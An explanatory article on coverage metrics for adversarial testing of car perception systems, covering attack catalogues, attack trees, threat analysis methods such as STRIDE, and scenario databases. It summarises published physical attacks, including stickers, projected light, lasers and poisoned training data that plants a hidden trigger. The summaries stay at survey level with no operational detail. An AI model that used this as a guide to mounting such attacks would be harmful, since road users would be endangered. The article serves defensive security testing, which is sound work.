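# Coverage metrics for adversarial testing of perception systems

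## What does it mean to say that tests covered the attack space?

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns camera, LiDAR (laser ranging) or radar signals into a description of a vehicle's surroundings. In adversarial testing, engineers try to mislead such a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. They often report the result with a coverage metric, which is the share of some list of threats, driving scenarios or internal network states that their tests exercised. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long measured what share of a program's statements their tests run.

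A physical attack is a deliberate change to objects, light or signals in the world that makes a perception system err. The attack space is the set of all attacks that an attacker with specified abilities could carry out against the system. A threat model is a description of those abilities and of the attacker's goals and knowledge. Nobody can list every attack in the attack space of a real vehicle, so tests that are said to cover the space actually cover a limited list used in its place.

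### A camera that recognises stop signs

Suppose a car has a forward camera and a neural network that finds and classifies traffic signs, and a tester wants to know whether an attacker can make it miss a stop sign. The attacker might alter the sign's surface with stickers or a printed poster, or project light onto the sign, which leaves no trace once the projector is off. The attacker might also leave the sign alone and distort the camera's image, for instance with a laser, infrared light or sound. Two recent reviews describe all these kinds of attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* (2026) draws on 48 studies of road vehicles. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' *SoK* (2025) draws on 121 papers and also covers drones and ground robots.

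Most of this research attacks academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested printed patches on four commercial car models. They computed the patterns on publicly available networks, without access to the cars' software, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source network and car, 28 showed no effect, but an attack succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

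Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a stop sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. As a simplified example, if a hiding attack fools the network nine times in ten and the car gets ten independent chances to see the sign, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memorisation, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. A tester therefore has to state whether the tests looked for attacks that fool the network or attacks that fool the car.

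### Coverage as a fraction

The textbook definition comes from the software testing researchers Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt. A coverage criterion is "a rule or collection of rules" that imposes test requirements on a set of tests, and the rules must describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. A test requirement is one item that some test has to exercise. For a set of tests T, the level of coverage is then:

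coverage(T) = (listed items that at least one test in T exercises) ÷ (all listed items)

Johnson's *Criteria-based Test Design*, course slides adapted from Ammann and Offutt's, illustrates the definition with a bag of jelly beans in six flavours and four colours. A taster who has tried lemon, pistachio, pear and tangerine has covered four of the six flavours, or 67%. Those same four beans are yellow, green, white and orange, so measured against the list of colours instead, the taster's coverage is 100%.

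The same exercise works with the real lists in the two reviews of attacks on vehicles. Suppose a team has tested its stop-sign camera against a sticker on the sign and an image projected onto the sign. Khan and colleagues list 20 attack methods and count these as two, because the attacker uses a different medium for each. Zhang and colleagues list 34 categories and put patches on signs and a projector attack in the same one, "camera sign misdetection". Zhang and colleagues also identify 12 attack routes that earlier work overlooked, which a careful tester might add to the list.

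| List | Items listed | Items exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, all methods | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, camera-based group only | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all categories | 34 | 1 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with the 12 overlooked routes | 46 | 1 | 2% |

Neither list is wrong. They differ partly in scope, since a stop-sign camera has no use for entries about satellite navigation, and partly in how finely the reviewers divide the attacks. But neither list covers the whole attack space. Khan and colleagues state that their list is limited to what the 48 papers contain, that they do not claim to have every possible attack, and that they expect new methods to appear. A team that tested all 20 entries would have covered only what researchers had published by then.

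The rule for counting an item as covered matters as much as the list of items. If one trial of one sticker on one car is enough to cover "sticker on a traffic sign", then any of the 28 unsuccessful combinations that Wang and colleagues ran would have covered it, and the team would have moved on without finding the two that work. There may also be items that no test can cover. Johnson notes that for most criteria no algorithm can identify all such items, so 100% coverage is usually out of reach even in ordinary software.

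Coverage metrics for perception systems commonly use three kinds of list. Threat coverage counts entries in a catalogue of attacks. Analysts often derive this catalogue from an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into steps. Scenario coverage counts driving situations, such as a stop sign at dusk in rain with a lorry ahead. Neural coverage counts internal states of the network. Its simplest form is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold.

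Whatever the list, a usable criterion should have some basic properties, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, name three. Adding tests must never lower the figure: if suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). The order of the tests must make no difference. And the figure must have a known maximum, so that a tester can see how much remains. A count of ticked boxes on a fixed list meets all of these, since a further test can tick a box but cannot untick one. (Lengthening the list can still lower the figure, as the last row of the table shows.)

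Some measures called coverage do not behave as coverage should. Kim and colleagues examine NLC, a 2023 measure of how widely the outputs of a network's neurons vary. For a single neuron, NLC reduces to the variance, the mean squared distance from the average. Two tests that drive the neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the original tests. NLC's designers avoided this drop by counting a test only when it raises the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The result is 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first and 100 if the ±10 pair does. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so it cannot be converted to a percentage.

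### Guiding the search and deciding when to stop

Kim and colleagues accept that a test generator could still use NLC as a score to maximize, apart from the problem with falling values. But a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Guiding test generation and deciding when to stop are the two main uses of any coverage figure, and people easily confuse them.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, treats a criterion either as a measurement, a number from 0 to 1, or as a stopping rule, which returns true or false. Anyone can turn the measurement into a stopping rule by picking a threshold, say 0.9, and declaring the tests adequate once the figure reaches it. Picking a threshold doesn't show how reliable the software is at 0.9, and Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software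 that passes remains unclear.

A list of attacks is useful for guiding a search if an hour spent on its untried attacks reveals new faults more often than another hour spent on familiar ones. If the list is a poor guide, the tester loses only an hour. But a decision to stop testing depends on a claim about everything the tests did not cover, both attacks missing from the list and untried variants of the attacks on it. Even a good record of finding faults does not support that claim, because the record contains only faults that the list led testers to find.

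*Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) discusses two well-known security bugs, one that coverage would have pointed to and one that it could have missed. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program skip the check of a server's signature. No test could reach the line that made the check, so a coverage report would have listed it as unexecuted, though Groce and colleagues doubt that busy developers would have acted on the report. In the Heartbleed bug, the encryption library OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the other party claimed to have sent, and so could send back passwords and keys from neighbouring memory. Tests could reach 100% line and branch coverage of that code without exposing the fault, provided that they always stated the correct length.

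The best evidence on how well coverage predicts fault detection also comes from ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 test suites at random from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. For faults, they used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change each, and they scored each suite by the share of mutants it detected. Across suites of all sizes, coverage and detection generally rose together, but larger suites have more of both. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the rank correlation between coverage and detection dropped from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about zero for the date library Joda Time. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.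 More demanding kinds of code coverage predicted detection hardly better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, again including Holmes, object to the method because coverage and suite size are so closely linked that fixing one inevitably weakens the apparent effect of the other, and because no developer builds a suite by drawing a set number of tests at random. They also point out that when the outcome is simply whether a suite catches a given fault, and nearly all suites of that size do, there is little variation left for coverage to explain. However good the criterion, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8 at a detection rate of 50%, and 0.58 at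 90%. (This ceiling applies less directly to the 2014 study, which scored suites on a sliding scale.) Chen and colleagues then took 231 real faults from Java programs and built suites by adding a test only if it raised coverage. These suites caught more faults than random suites of equal size until coverage was complete. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, while selection by mutants could still improve the suite.

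Data from Groce and colleagues help to reconcile the two. They generated 192 suites for one version of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, gave each suite 30 minutes, and counted real faults by tracing failures to the later code changes that repaired them. Branch coverage and faults found had a correlation of 0.31. Half the suites, however, came from an improved generation method, and within either half the correlation all but vanished. Coverage had picked out the better method, and among suites from the same method it was no help. (In the next version of the engine a correlation of 0.29 did survive among suites from the older method.)

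Based on this evidence, coverage is reasonably useful for guiding tests but is weak evidence that testing was sufficient, even when the faults are accidental and a tool can list every statement in the program. Testers of a camera system that recognizes stop signs have no complete list of possible attacks, and the attacker chooses which one to use.

### Three meanings of "rare"

A tester who stops testing hopes to conclude that the remaining vulnerabilities are rare. For ordinary software, Groce and colleagues distinguish between undetected defects that are very few and those so improbable that they are unlikely to cause trouble. In security, "rare" can also mean that weaknesses are hard for an attacker to find, and a system can be safe in one of these three senses but not in another.

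A stop-sign sticker made of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, has 2 to the power of 400 possible patterns, or about 10 to the power of 120. If one in a trillion makes the camera miss the sign, a tester who draws patterns at random will almost certainly never see a failure. Failures are improbable under that distribution, but about 10 to the power of 108 patterns still cause one. These patterns need not be hard to find, because an attacker does not draw at random and can compute a promising pattern on a public network, as researchers do. Calling failures improbable also means nothing until someone specifies the distribution. A figure for residual risk, the probability that the next test drawn in the same way reveals a failure not yet seen, holds only for that way of drawing tests.

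The commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested are the opposite case. Only two of 30 combinations worked, but the materials were cheap printed patches, the methods were already public, and someone with access to an affected car could have found the weakness in a handful of trials. After that, an attack on that car would almost certainly succeed, because the attacker would have no reason to use the other 28 combinations.

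The effort needed to find a weakness also depends on who the attacker is. Khan and colleagues include attacks in which someone tampers with a network's training data so that a particular object, such as an arrangement of traffic cones, later triggers an error in lane detection. If someone did the same to the stop-sign camera, the weakness might be a single trigger that never appears in ordinary traffic. An outsider could search for years without finding it, but the person who planted it would not have to search. A claim that the remaining weaknesses take a lot of effort to find therefore holds only for the attacker described in the threat model.

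## Can a threat analysis list every attack?

In the car industry, engineers record their threat models during a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the procedure, and carmakers rely on it to meet UN Regulation 155, which governs the approval of new vehicle types. A TARA produces a list of threats with a risk rating for each. A threat coverage figure based on that list is less informative the more attacks the analysts left out.

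### From assets to risk ratings

The analyst first lists the assets, which are components, data or communications worth protecting, and notes whether each needs confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the stop-sign camera, one asset is the list of signs that the camera system sends to the car's planning software. This list needs integrity. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if the asset loses that property. In this case, the car drives through a junction and hits another vehicle. A threat scenario describes the cause, which here is someone making the camera miss the sign. An attack path is the series of deliberate actions that leads to this, such as computing a pattern using a public neural network, printing it and sticking it on the sign.

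The analyst then rates impact, from negligible to severe, and feasibility, from very low to high. Impact covers safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy. In one common method for rating feasibility, the analyst scores each step of an attack on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. Higher scores mean a harder attack. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the carmaker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

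In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the procedure to a camera system much like the one in the example. In one of their threat scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rate the impact high, because of the possible crash, and the feasibility medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is high, and they propose to reduce it by training the network on such attacks. For another threat, a delay in passing perception results to the planning software, they rate the feasibility low and accept the risk with monitoring.

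Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* that ISO/SAE 21434 fixes the order of these steps but prescribes no method for finding attack paths. Their case study, taken from an annex to the standard, concerns headlamps that dip automatically when a camera detects an approaching car. In one damage scenario, the lamps stay dipped all night. Marques and colleagues name three interfaces an attacker might use to get in: Bluetooth, the cellular connection and the diagnostic port. An attacker could presumably also keep the headlamps dipped by shining a lamp at the camera, without using any of these interfaces. An analyst who thinks of attacks as messages on a network may miss this possibility.

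### Counting leaves and counting paths

Analysts often draw attack paths as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and single actions as the leaves. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. An attack path is a set of leaves that together achieve the goal, but would not if any leaf were removed.

Leaf coverage is the share of leaves that appear in at least one test, and path coverage is the share of complete paths that the team has tried. To count the paths, the analyst starts from the bottom with one path per leaf, then adds the branches' counts at each OR node and multiplies them at each AND node. Here is an invented tree for the goal "the camera misses the stop sign", with an OR node at the top.

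| Branch | Leaves | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the sign: one of three ways to obtain a pattern AND one of three ways to mount it | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Project light onto the sign: from the roadside OR from a moving vehicle | 2 | 2 |
| Dazzle the camera: with a laser OR with infrared light | 2 | 2 |
| Blur the image with sound AND mount a patch that works only on blurred images | 2 | 1 |
| Whole tree | 12 | 14 |

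The last branch is based on a published attack that Zhang and colleagues describe in their review. In that attack, the patch causes camera errors only when the sound is also present.

Suppose the team runs six tests. Three of them pair each pattern with a different mounting, which covers all six leaves of the first branch but only three of its nine paths. The other three use a roadside projector, a laser and infrared light. Together, the six tests cover 9 of 12 leaves (75%) but only 6 of 14 paths (43%). Even full leaf coverage can leave some combinations of pattern and mounting untested.

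A second analyst reads the tree and adds four leaves, each a separate way to reach the goal: a transparent film on the lens, electromagnetic interference with the camera, tampering with the network's training data, and a projected image that slows the network down. Leaf coverage falls to 9 of 16, or 56%, and path coverage to 6 of 18, or 33%, although the tests and the car are the same. The lower figures are based on better information, but a manager who compares the two reports will see a decline. A team that has promised a high percentage also has a reason not to ask a second analyst to review the tree.

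Missing leaves distort the risk rating too. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the five feasibility scores are passed up the tree. An AND node takes the highest score among its branches for each factor, since the attacker must complete the hardest step. An OR node takes the scores of the branch with the lowest total, since the attacker will choose the easiest branch.

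Suppose computing a pattern scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for equipment, and mounting it unseen scores 4 for opportunity, with zeros elsewhere, for a total of 9. If the projector scores 12 and every other route scores higher, the goal gets a 9, the score of its easiest route. But if a working pattern is available for download, the attacker needs only the printer, which scores 1, and the opportunity, which scores 4, so the total drops to 5. When the tree omits an alternative, the goal can look harder to reach than it is, but never easier, so an incomplete tree may be falsely reassuring.

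The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes each step. Yang and colleagues examined the modules that control the door locks in two cars. In both, the attack route runs from the infotainment unit through a gateway to the module, so the two attack trees are identical on a coarse diagram. But the first car's gateway ran an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known flaw. The second car's gateway had a newer version that fixed the flaw, but it exposed a debugging port that the first one lacked. The attack's feasibility rating was medium for the first car and high for the second. Testing "compromise the gateway" on one car would therefore not justify marking that leaf as covered for the other.

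### How pruning raises the figure

No company can test everything, so analysts drop the attack paths that look too hard or too harmless. In the invented tree with 12 leaves, three remain untested: the projector on a moving vehicle, the sound source and the patch that depends on it. If the analyst rates all three infeasible and removes them, leaf coverage rises from 9 of 12 (75%) to 9 of 9 (100%), again without any new tests.

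Yang and colleagues' published ratings for an example network of vehicle computers show how much can be left out this way. Each cell below gives the risk value and, in brackets, the number of threat scenarios that received it. None of the scenarios had a negligible impact.

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 (2) | 4 (14) | 3 (2) |
| Medium | 4 (4) | 3 (6) | 2 (17) |
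| Low | 3 (9) | 2 (6) | 2 (1) |
| Very low | 2 (7) | 1 (9) | 1 (24) |

They hold that penetration testers, who attack the real system, should check every scenario with a value of 3 or more, which is 37 of the 101. A team that tested all 37 could truthfully report covering either 100% of the threats that matter or 37% of the threats on the list. Seven of the scenarios with values below 3 have severe consequences and stay untested only because someone judged the attack very hard to carry out.

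Such a judgement can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Pavlitska and colleagues accept the delay between perception and planning and rate it low because they regard it as an internal matter. That rating does not cover attacks that slow down detection itself from outside the car. Zhang and colleagues describe published attacks that do this with a projected image or with laser pulses aimed at the LiDAR, in some cases delaying detection by more than eight seconds.

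Testers are also unlikely to discover a wrong rating afterwards. In the four vehicle projects of Yang and colleagues, only paths with at least medium feasibility were candidates for penetration testing. The testers confirmed 11 of them, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed the weaknesses. This is good evidence that the analysis can find real attacks, but it doesn't show how many of the low-rated paths would have worked, because those paths were not tested. A coverage report can at least avoid adding to the problem by giving the figures for the full and pruned lists side by side, with the reason for each exclusion.

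### How much do analysts miss?

Several experiments have tested how well people carry out a threat analysis. Most concern STRIDE, a Microsoft method whose name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then considers which of the six threats could occur at each element.

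Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 computer science students in their last master's year apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. They computed two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ (correct threats reported + threats overlooked)

Recall is similar to a coverage figure, but it measures the share of threats that analysts find rather than the share of items that tests cover. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of students reached an average precision of 0.81 and an average recall of 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls, and reached a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. Most of the threats the students listed were correct, but they missed 64% to 69%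 of the threats in the system.

Scandariato and colleagues scored recall against the catalogue of threat trees in the STRIDE handbook, which the students had to use, so every threat counted as missed was in that catalogue. Threats outside it did not count as overlooked, and a team that reported one would have had it marked as incorrect, since a correct threat had to match a leaf of one of the trees. The study therefore measures how well people apply the catalogue but does not show how complete it is.

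The best team found 53 correct threats and overlooked 2, while the worst found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more. No particular threat was repeatedly overlooked, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the number of threats was overwhelming, since the trees for denial of service alone have 20 leaves. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed 7 working days to go through every element of the smallest diagram, and 26 days for the largest. Yet most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not seem aware of how much they had missed.

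Professionals may do better, though the one industrial comparison here is small. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had two teams from the automotive industry, seven people in all, analyse the same system, a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those. Neither team reported a wrong threat, but of the 12 threats the STRIDE team found and the 13 the eSTRIDE team found, only 6 were the same.

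Tuma and colleagues' counts give an upper limit on recall, which they did not measure. The STRIDE team found 12 threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, with 6 in common, so together they found 19 different threats. The STRIDE team found at most 63% of the threats that existed and the eSTRIDE team at most 68%, and both percentages are lower if there were threats that neither team found. Statisticians can estimate the number of threats both teams missed from the overlap between the two lists, if the teams worked independently enough. The eSTRIDE team found 8 high-priority threats, including all 4 that the STRIDE team found. With one team per method, the difference could come from the people as easily as from the procedure.

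Of the six threats that only the other team reported, the eSTRIDE team skipped three because the method's rules excluded those parts of the diagram. It considered the other three and judged them infeasible. None was of high priority, so the effort saved may have justified leaving them out. But Tuma and colleagues counted all six as correct threats, and a coverage figure based on the eSTRIDE list would not have shown that they were missing.

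Assumptions can also remove threats from an analysis. One student team in the study by Scandariato and colleagues assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which eliminated several denial-of-service threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen studied 640 assumptions in 96 threat models and found that the assumptions served mainly to exclude threats. Assuming that "nobody can reach the sign without being noticed" would remove a whole branch of the stop-sign tree.

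Researchers measure how many reported threats are wrong more often than how many threats were missed. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system. Average precision was 0.40 for students who worked through the diagram element by element and 0.43 for those who went by the interactions between elements, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the earlier experiment. Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats, although the earlier experiment had found a difference in recall between the two variants. An examiner can measure precision by judging each threat the students reported, but measuring recall requires a list of every threat they should have found, and no such list exists for a real vehicle.

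All the recall figures come from ordinary software, and the only ones measured directly come from students. No comparable measurement exists for analysts assessing a camera or a LiDAR. They are unlikely to miss far fewer threats, because STRIDE focuses on the data inside a system, and a sticker on a road sign is outside it.

### How complete are the published catalogues?

An analyst who may not think of every attack can start from those that others have published. The most recent catalogue for road vehicles, by Khan and colleagues, lists 20 methods. They searched academic databases for terms such as "LiDAR spoofing" and "sensor security", collected 124 candidate papers and kept 48 from 2019 to 2025. An attack enters such a catalogue only if a researcher had the equipment to try it, got a result worth publishing and described it in words that the search would catch. The catalogue therefore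 misses attacks that criminals keep secret or that a manufacturer found and quietly fixed.

Of those 48 studies, Khan and colleagues count 41 that manipulate the input to a sensor, 7 that attack the processing, for instance by poisoning training data or slowing down object tracking, and 6 that attack sensor fusion, the stage at which the car combines data from its camera, LiDAR and radar. (Some studies count more than once.) Sixteen of the 48 recommend sensor fusion as a defence, usually without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

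Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their larger set of papers. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only 4 on a system with sensor fusion. A team could therefore try every published attack on its camera and still know very little about the car's sensor fusion, which determines how much the car relies on the camera.

A LiDAR cannot read the face of a stop sign as a camera does, but a map that records where the stop signs are may still enable the car to stop. Zhang and colleagues note that the published attacks on sign detection lead to a traffic violation only under certain conditions, including that the car has no such map data. The catalogue entry "camera sign misdetection" does not indicate whether an attacker could also interfere with the map or with the car's estimate of its position on the map.

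Both reviews also add new attacks to those they list from published work. Khan and colleagues propose combining infrared light on the camera with false laser pulses on the LiDAR, and show in simulation that this can make a fusion system detect an object that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues add their 12 overlooked attack routes. If a few experts could find new attacks while reviewing published ones, a determined attacker probably can too.

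### Language models as threat analysts

Language models are trained on far more text about attacks than any analyst has read, and they do not tire during long analyses, so they seem well suited to this work. The most detailed test in a car setting is of DefenseWeaver, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The user supplies a model of the vehicle's components and connections, along with a threat scenario that names the attacker's target and the possible entry points. The program finds all routes from the entry points to the target and splits them into single components. One instance of the language model proposes attack steps for each component, a second joins the pieces into a tree and sends back any that do not fit, and a third rates feasibility and impact. Xiaomi and the supplier UAES already use the system, which has produced more than 8,200 attack trees.

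Seven security professionals compared DefenseWeaver's attack trees with their own for six systems: four vehicle components, a drone and a ship's navigation display. They marked each other's trees and DefenseWeaver's from 1 to 4 for logic, lack of redundancy, novelty, detail and fit with the actual configuration. DefenseWeaver scored 105% higher than the humans on novelty, 44% higher on fit, 41% higher on detail and about the same on logic. It took less than half a minute per case. It also listed the debugging port in the second of the two cars with the door-lock modules, which some of the experts had missed because they treated the cars as nearly the same.

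Yang and colleagues conclude that the system offers more complete coverage of potential threats, but none of the five marks measures that. A tree with half the attacks missing could earn full marks for logic, detail, fit and lack of redundancy. Novelty comes closest, since others are likely to have left out an unusual attack. But the novelty mark only assesses attacks that are in the tree, and the reviewers could miss an absent branch as easily as they had in their own trees.

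The drone and ship cases come closer to testing recall, because Yang and colleagues compared the output with attacks already in the literature. DefenseWeaver reproduced both known attacks on the drone and both on the ship, and added one more for each. Reproducing all four is encouraging, but four is a very small sample, and the language model's training data may have included published attacks.

The design also sets a limit that better models would not remove. DefenseWeaver searches for routes between the entry points and the target that the user has named, and discards components that are not on any such route. To find an attack on the stop-sign camera through the sign's surface, someone would first have to think of that surface as an entry point.

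Zhang and colleagues gave three models (OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the text of papers on sensor attacks and asked for a diagram of how each attack's effects spread through the vehicle. Between 65% and 70% of the diagrams had no errors, 25% to 30% had one or two, and at most 5% had several. The models also suggested stronger versions of the attacks, and experts judged 80% to 100% of these suggestions valid. These results also measure precision. Because the models were given the papers, their main task was to describe a known attack correctly, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

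Newer models have since outperformed all of these, and a current one might well miss fewer threats. Neither study counted omissions, so the scores don't measure this. A fair test would have a model analyse a vehicle whose weaknesses were discovered only after the model's training ended, then count how many of them it listed.

### What a written list makes possible

A threat analysis cannot list every attack, and few practitioners would claim that it can. It is still worth doing, partly because gaps are easier to find in a written list. The second analyst could add four leaves to the stop-sign tree only because the first had written down twelve. Others can also dispute the feasibility ratings, and when a new attack is published, a team can check within minutes whether its tree has a place for it.

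The exercise also seems to change what people notice. In the third year of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the teams wrote security requirements before and after they used STRIDE. Before, they assumed that users would somehow prove who they were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions, and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. There were only four teams and no control group, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

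A model of the system's structure can reveal attacks that nobody has tried, which a catalogue of past attacks cannot. Zhang and colleagues draw a graph with three kinds of node: things an attacker can do to a sensor, errors inside the vehicle, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link carries a condition. For example, an error that lasts for a single camera frame will not get past the tracking software, which follows objects over time and ignores brief lapses. Two experts separately drew the graph for each published attack, then reconciled their versions.

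In one example, false laser pulses make a LiDAR detect a car that isn't there. The most obvious way to force an emergency stop is to place this phantom right in front of the victim. With modern sensors that is hard to do at less than about five metres, so an analyst might well prune the attack. But the graph contains a second route, in which the phantom appears further away and moves. The prediction software then extrapolates the phantom's path, predicts a collision and makes the car brake.

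Zhang and colleagues found their 12 additions by looking for routes of this kind that no paper had used, and they tried three of them on recorded driving data. In one, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history and began tracking it as a new motorcycle, without enough data yet to predict any movement. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fusion system missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position led it to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

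In all three trials, the researchers inserted the error directly into the software. They showed that the later steps in the chain follow from that error, but not whether an attacker on the road could cause it. The number 12 is also not an exact count of attacks, because four of the entries are clusters of attacks.

A graph also defines what a claim of completeness covers. An analyst can check every route through a finite set of nodes and links and report which ones the team has tested, but the check covers only the nodes the analyst chose. Zhang and colleagues assume a vehicle with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and exclude cars in which one large network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a car may have no separate tracking software to attack, so an analyst would have to draw a new graph before looking for the missing routes.

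## What does scenario coverage measure when someone is attacking?

Scenario coverage measures how many kinds of driving situation the tests include, whereas a threat analysis lists what an attacker might do to a car. Developers of automated vehicles already keep large databases of driving situations, partly because regulators expect it. A security tester might hope to add attacks to one of these databases, but whether that works depends on what the existing coverage figures measure.

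### Scenarios, categories and tags

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines a scenario as a quantitative description of what the car under test does, what the road is like, and how other vehicles move during one stretch of driving. A scenario category describes the same things in words only. "Approaching a stop sign behind a lorry" is a category, and every recorded approach of that kind is a scenario in that category. A tag marks a further detail, such as dusk or rain.

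They recommend taking the tags from the description of the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as town streets in daylight or light rain. That description may also have gaps. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

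Tag coverage measures whether a database holds enough scenarios for every pairing of a tag with a category. The user picks a target number n, and N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L:

tag coverage(n) = sum over all pairs of min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Suppose a small database for the stop-sign camera has two categories and two tags, with these counts:

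| Category | Dusk | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, clear road | 40 | 12 |
| Stop sign, lorry ahead | 10 | 3 |

At n = 1, coverage is 100%. At n = 10, the cells contribute 10, 10, 10 and 3, so coverage is 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. The 30 surplus recordings at dusk do not make up for the missing ones in rain.

De Gelder and colleagues tested the metric on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the car under test and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, with 18 tags. The emptiest of the 180 category-tag cells held 12 scenarios, so tag coverage at n = 10 was 100%. Coverage at n = 100, calculated from their published counts, is 96.6%, even though that cell has only 12 of the 100 scenarios it needs.

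A second metric measures how much of the recorded driving the categories describe. M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t:

time coverage(n) = sum over all moments of min(n, M(t)) ÷ (n × number of moments)

At n = 1, time coverage of HighD was about 75%. During the remaining quarter of the time, either there was no other vehicle around or none was doing anything that matched a category. Adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", brings the figure to 100% without any new recordings. ("Ego vehicle" is the usual term for the car under test.)

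Adding four leaves to the stop sign's attack tree lowered the coverage, because the leaves were the denominator. Time coverage divides by recorded time, so adding categories can only raise it. Vague categories raise it most easily. De Gelder and colleagues point out that "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would be enough for 100% coverage, even if the scenarios left out the path of an important vehicle.

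The same new category makes full tag coverage impossible. It adds 18 cells, one of which pairs "no leading vehicle" with the tag for a vehicle in front in the same lane. No recording can fill that cell, so tag coverage can reach at most 197 of 198 cells. Before trusting either percentage, a reader needs to see the list of categories and know whether it determines the numerator or the denominator.

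Neither denominator includes attacks. The 18 tags for HighD describe types of vehicle and their positions, speeds and manoeuvres, but not light, weather or signs. The database scores 100% even though it contains no stop signs, and therefore none altered with a sticker. A database for town streets would include stop signs, but recordings of ordinary traffic are unlikely to show someone projecting an image onto one. The list may not even cover the position of an attacker's vehicle. None of the 10 categories gives a main role to a vehicle two lanes away, so a van carrying a projector there would be part of the background.

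### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage in 2015 to measure the testing of robots and automated vehicles. It is the proportion of all possible situations that the tests include. Each situation is a starting state with rules for how it can develop, so other vehicles can react to the car under test. Alexander and colleagues wanted a measure that can reach 100% in practice, which rules out kilometres driven and the number of failures found.

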